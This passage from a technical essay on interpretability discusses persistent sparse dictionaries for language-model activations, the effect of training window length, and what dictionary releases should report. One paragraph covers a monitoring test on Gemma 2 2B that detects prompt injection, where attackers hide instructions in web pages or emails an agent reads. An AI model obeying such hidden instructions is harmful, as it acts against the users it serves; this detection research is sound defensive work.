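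The 62% conflicts with the results of Lubana and colleagues, whose dictionary matched the best standard one on web text. They trained on a billion activations, twice as many as in the comparison, and a component with over a billion weights may need that many. The comparison also comes from the developers of a competing design. But the persistent dictionary's score relies on about 560 active states per token. When the decoder could use only the 20 largest, the variance explained fell to 69%, compared with 72% for the standard dictionary.

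The most practical test was monitoring for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. Gemma 2 2B processed recorded agent transcripts, and a simple classifier learned to detect injections from the latents at the end of the suspicious text. The classifier was then applied up to 350 tokens later without retraining, and it stayed more accurate with the slowest 1% of persistent latents than with the fast latents or the standard dictionaries.

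The running state can explain only part of this. The slowest Gemma latent among the paper's examples has r = 0.918, which leaves 1.4% of an activation after 50 tokens and almost nothing after 350. A latent at the maximum of 0.999 would keep 70% after 350 tokens, but for most slow latents the signal must come from new activations, which the paper also mentions as a source. These occur because Gemma's own activations still contain information about the injection.

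These designs could have length problems of their own. A predictor that uses attention has to spread it over more tokens in a longer text, just as the language model does. A running state that starts at zero can also keep growing past the last token position seen in training. With a constant activation of 1 and r = 0.999, the state reaches 0.23 at token 256 and 0.95 at token 3,000, about four times the highest value in training. At r = 0.918, it reaches 0.95 within 36 tokens, so this growth would affect only extremely slow latents.

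### Is a 256-token window enough?

The persistent dictionaries were trained on 256-token texts. The paper justifies this length with the Pythia-160M test described earlier, in which the median persistence coefficient rose by only about 0.03 between 32-token and 512-token windows. It concludes that window length has only a marginal effect and that 256 tokens capture the stable range.

This is convincing for most latents. The 95th percentile rose by about 0.027 per doubling of the window, reaching 0.502 at 512 tokens. If that rate continued up to 32,768 tokens, the 95th percentile would be about 0.66, and a latent at that percentile would still lose half its state in less than two tokens.

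The conclusion is much weaker for the slowest latents, which matter most for long texts. The monitoring result depends on the top 1% of latents, but the reported range stops at the 95th percentile. A short window also makes a very slow latent hard to learn, because its state has barely built up when the text ends. Larger models may need longer windows. With the window fixed at 256 tokens, the median coefficient was 0.125 for Pythia-160M and 0.338 for Pythia-12B.

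Another measurement in the paper suggests that some information lasts well beyond 256 tokens. After a latent in a standard dictionary activates, the model's later activations stay shifted in that latent's direction. The shift shrinks roughly in proportion to τ^(−0.32), where τ is the number of tokens since the activation. On that curve, the shift after 512 tokens, the longest distance tested, is 14% of its size after one token. A state that shrinks by a fixed percentage at each token can't follow such a curve over a long range.

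The window test also measured only the coefficients, so it can't show whether a dictionary trained on 256-token contexts reconstructs token 5,000 as well as one trained on 8,192-token contexts.

Longer windows would reduce the number of texts in each training step for this design because the tokens must stay in order. Each step uses about 2,048 activations, which come from eight texts at 256 tokens per text but would all come from one text at 2,048 tokens. The temporal dictionary avoids this problem because its developers can shuffle pairs from many texts. They could also pair tokens thousands of positions apart, though the language model would then have to process long texts. Turn-averaged dictionaries avoid the problem too, because they reduce each message to a single vector before training.

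### What a release should report

Publishing added loss at both the training length and arbitrary lengths, as Marks proposed, would have revealed the GPT-2 problem immediately. But the arbitrary lengths need to be specified, because a set of mostly short texts can hide a failure at late positions.

Added loss depends on the text and the model as well as the dictionary. When He and colleagues applied a Llama Scope dictionary to the instruction-tuned version of Llama with chat data, the added loss was 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the base model. They attribute the difference to tasks that are less sensitive to errors, not to a better fit. A low added loss on long documents could have the same cause.

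A more useful report would divide long documents into position ranges whose upper limits double (up to 1,024 tokens, 1,025 to 2,048, and so on) and use the same documents for every range.

| What to report | Why a user needs it |
|---|---|
| Training window, and whether documents were truncated, chunked or packed | It shows which positions and how much preceding text the training data covered |
| Tokens left out of training and evaluation | Oversized activations at a few tokens can dominate the error |
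| Reconstruction error in each range, raw and divided by that range's variance | It separates a worse fit from larger activations |
| L0 in each range | A rise can hide part of the increase in error, or indicate false activations |
| Added loss in each range, replacing activations only there | It keeps errors at earlier tokens out of the result |
| How often each latent is active in each range | It reveals latents that switch on or off with position |
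| Length of the texts used to write latent descriptions | A description based on 128-token examples may not hold at token 9,000 |

Developers should also report the number of documents and how much the results vary between them. Two hundred documents of 32,768 tokens each contain about 6.6 million tokens, but tokens from the same document are too similar to count as independent evidence.

For Llama-3.1-8B, this evaluation would need less than an hour of language-model computation for each dictionary. One pass through those 200 documents would take about seven minutes on the graphics card assumed above, and measuring added loss in six position ranges would take six more passes.
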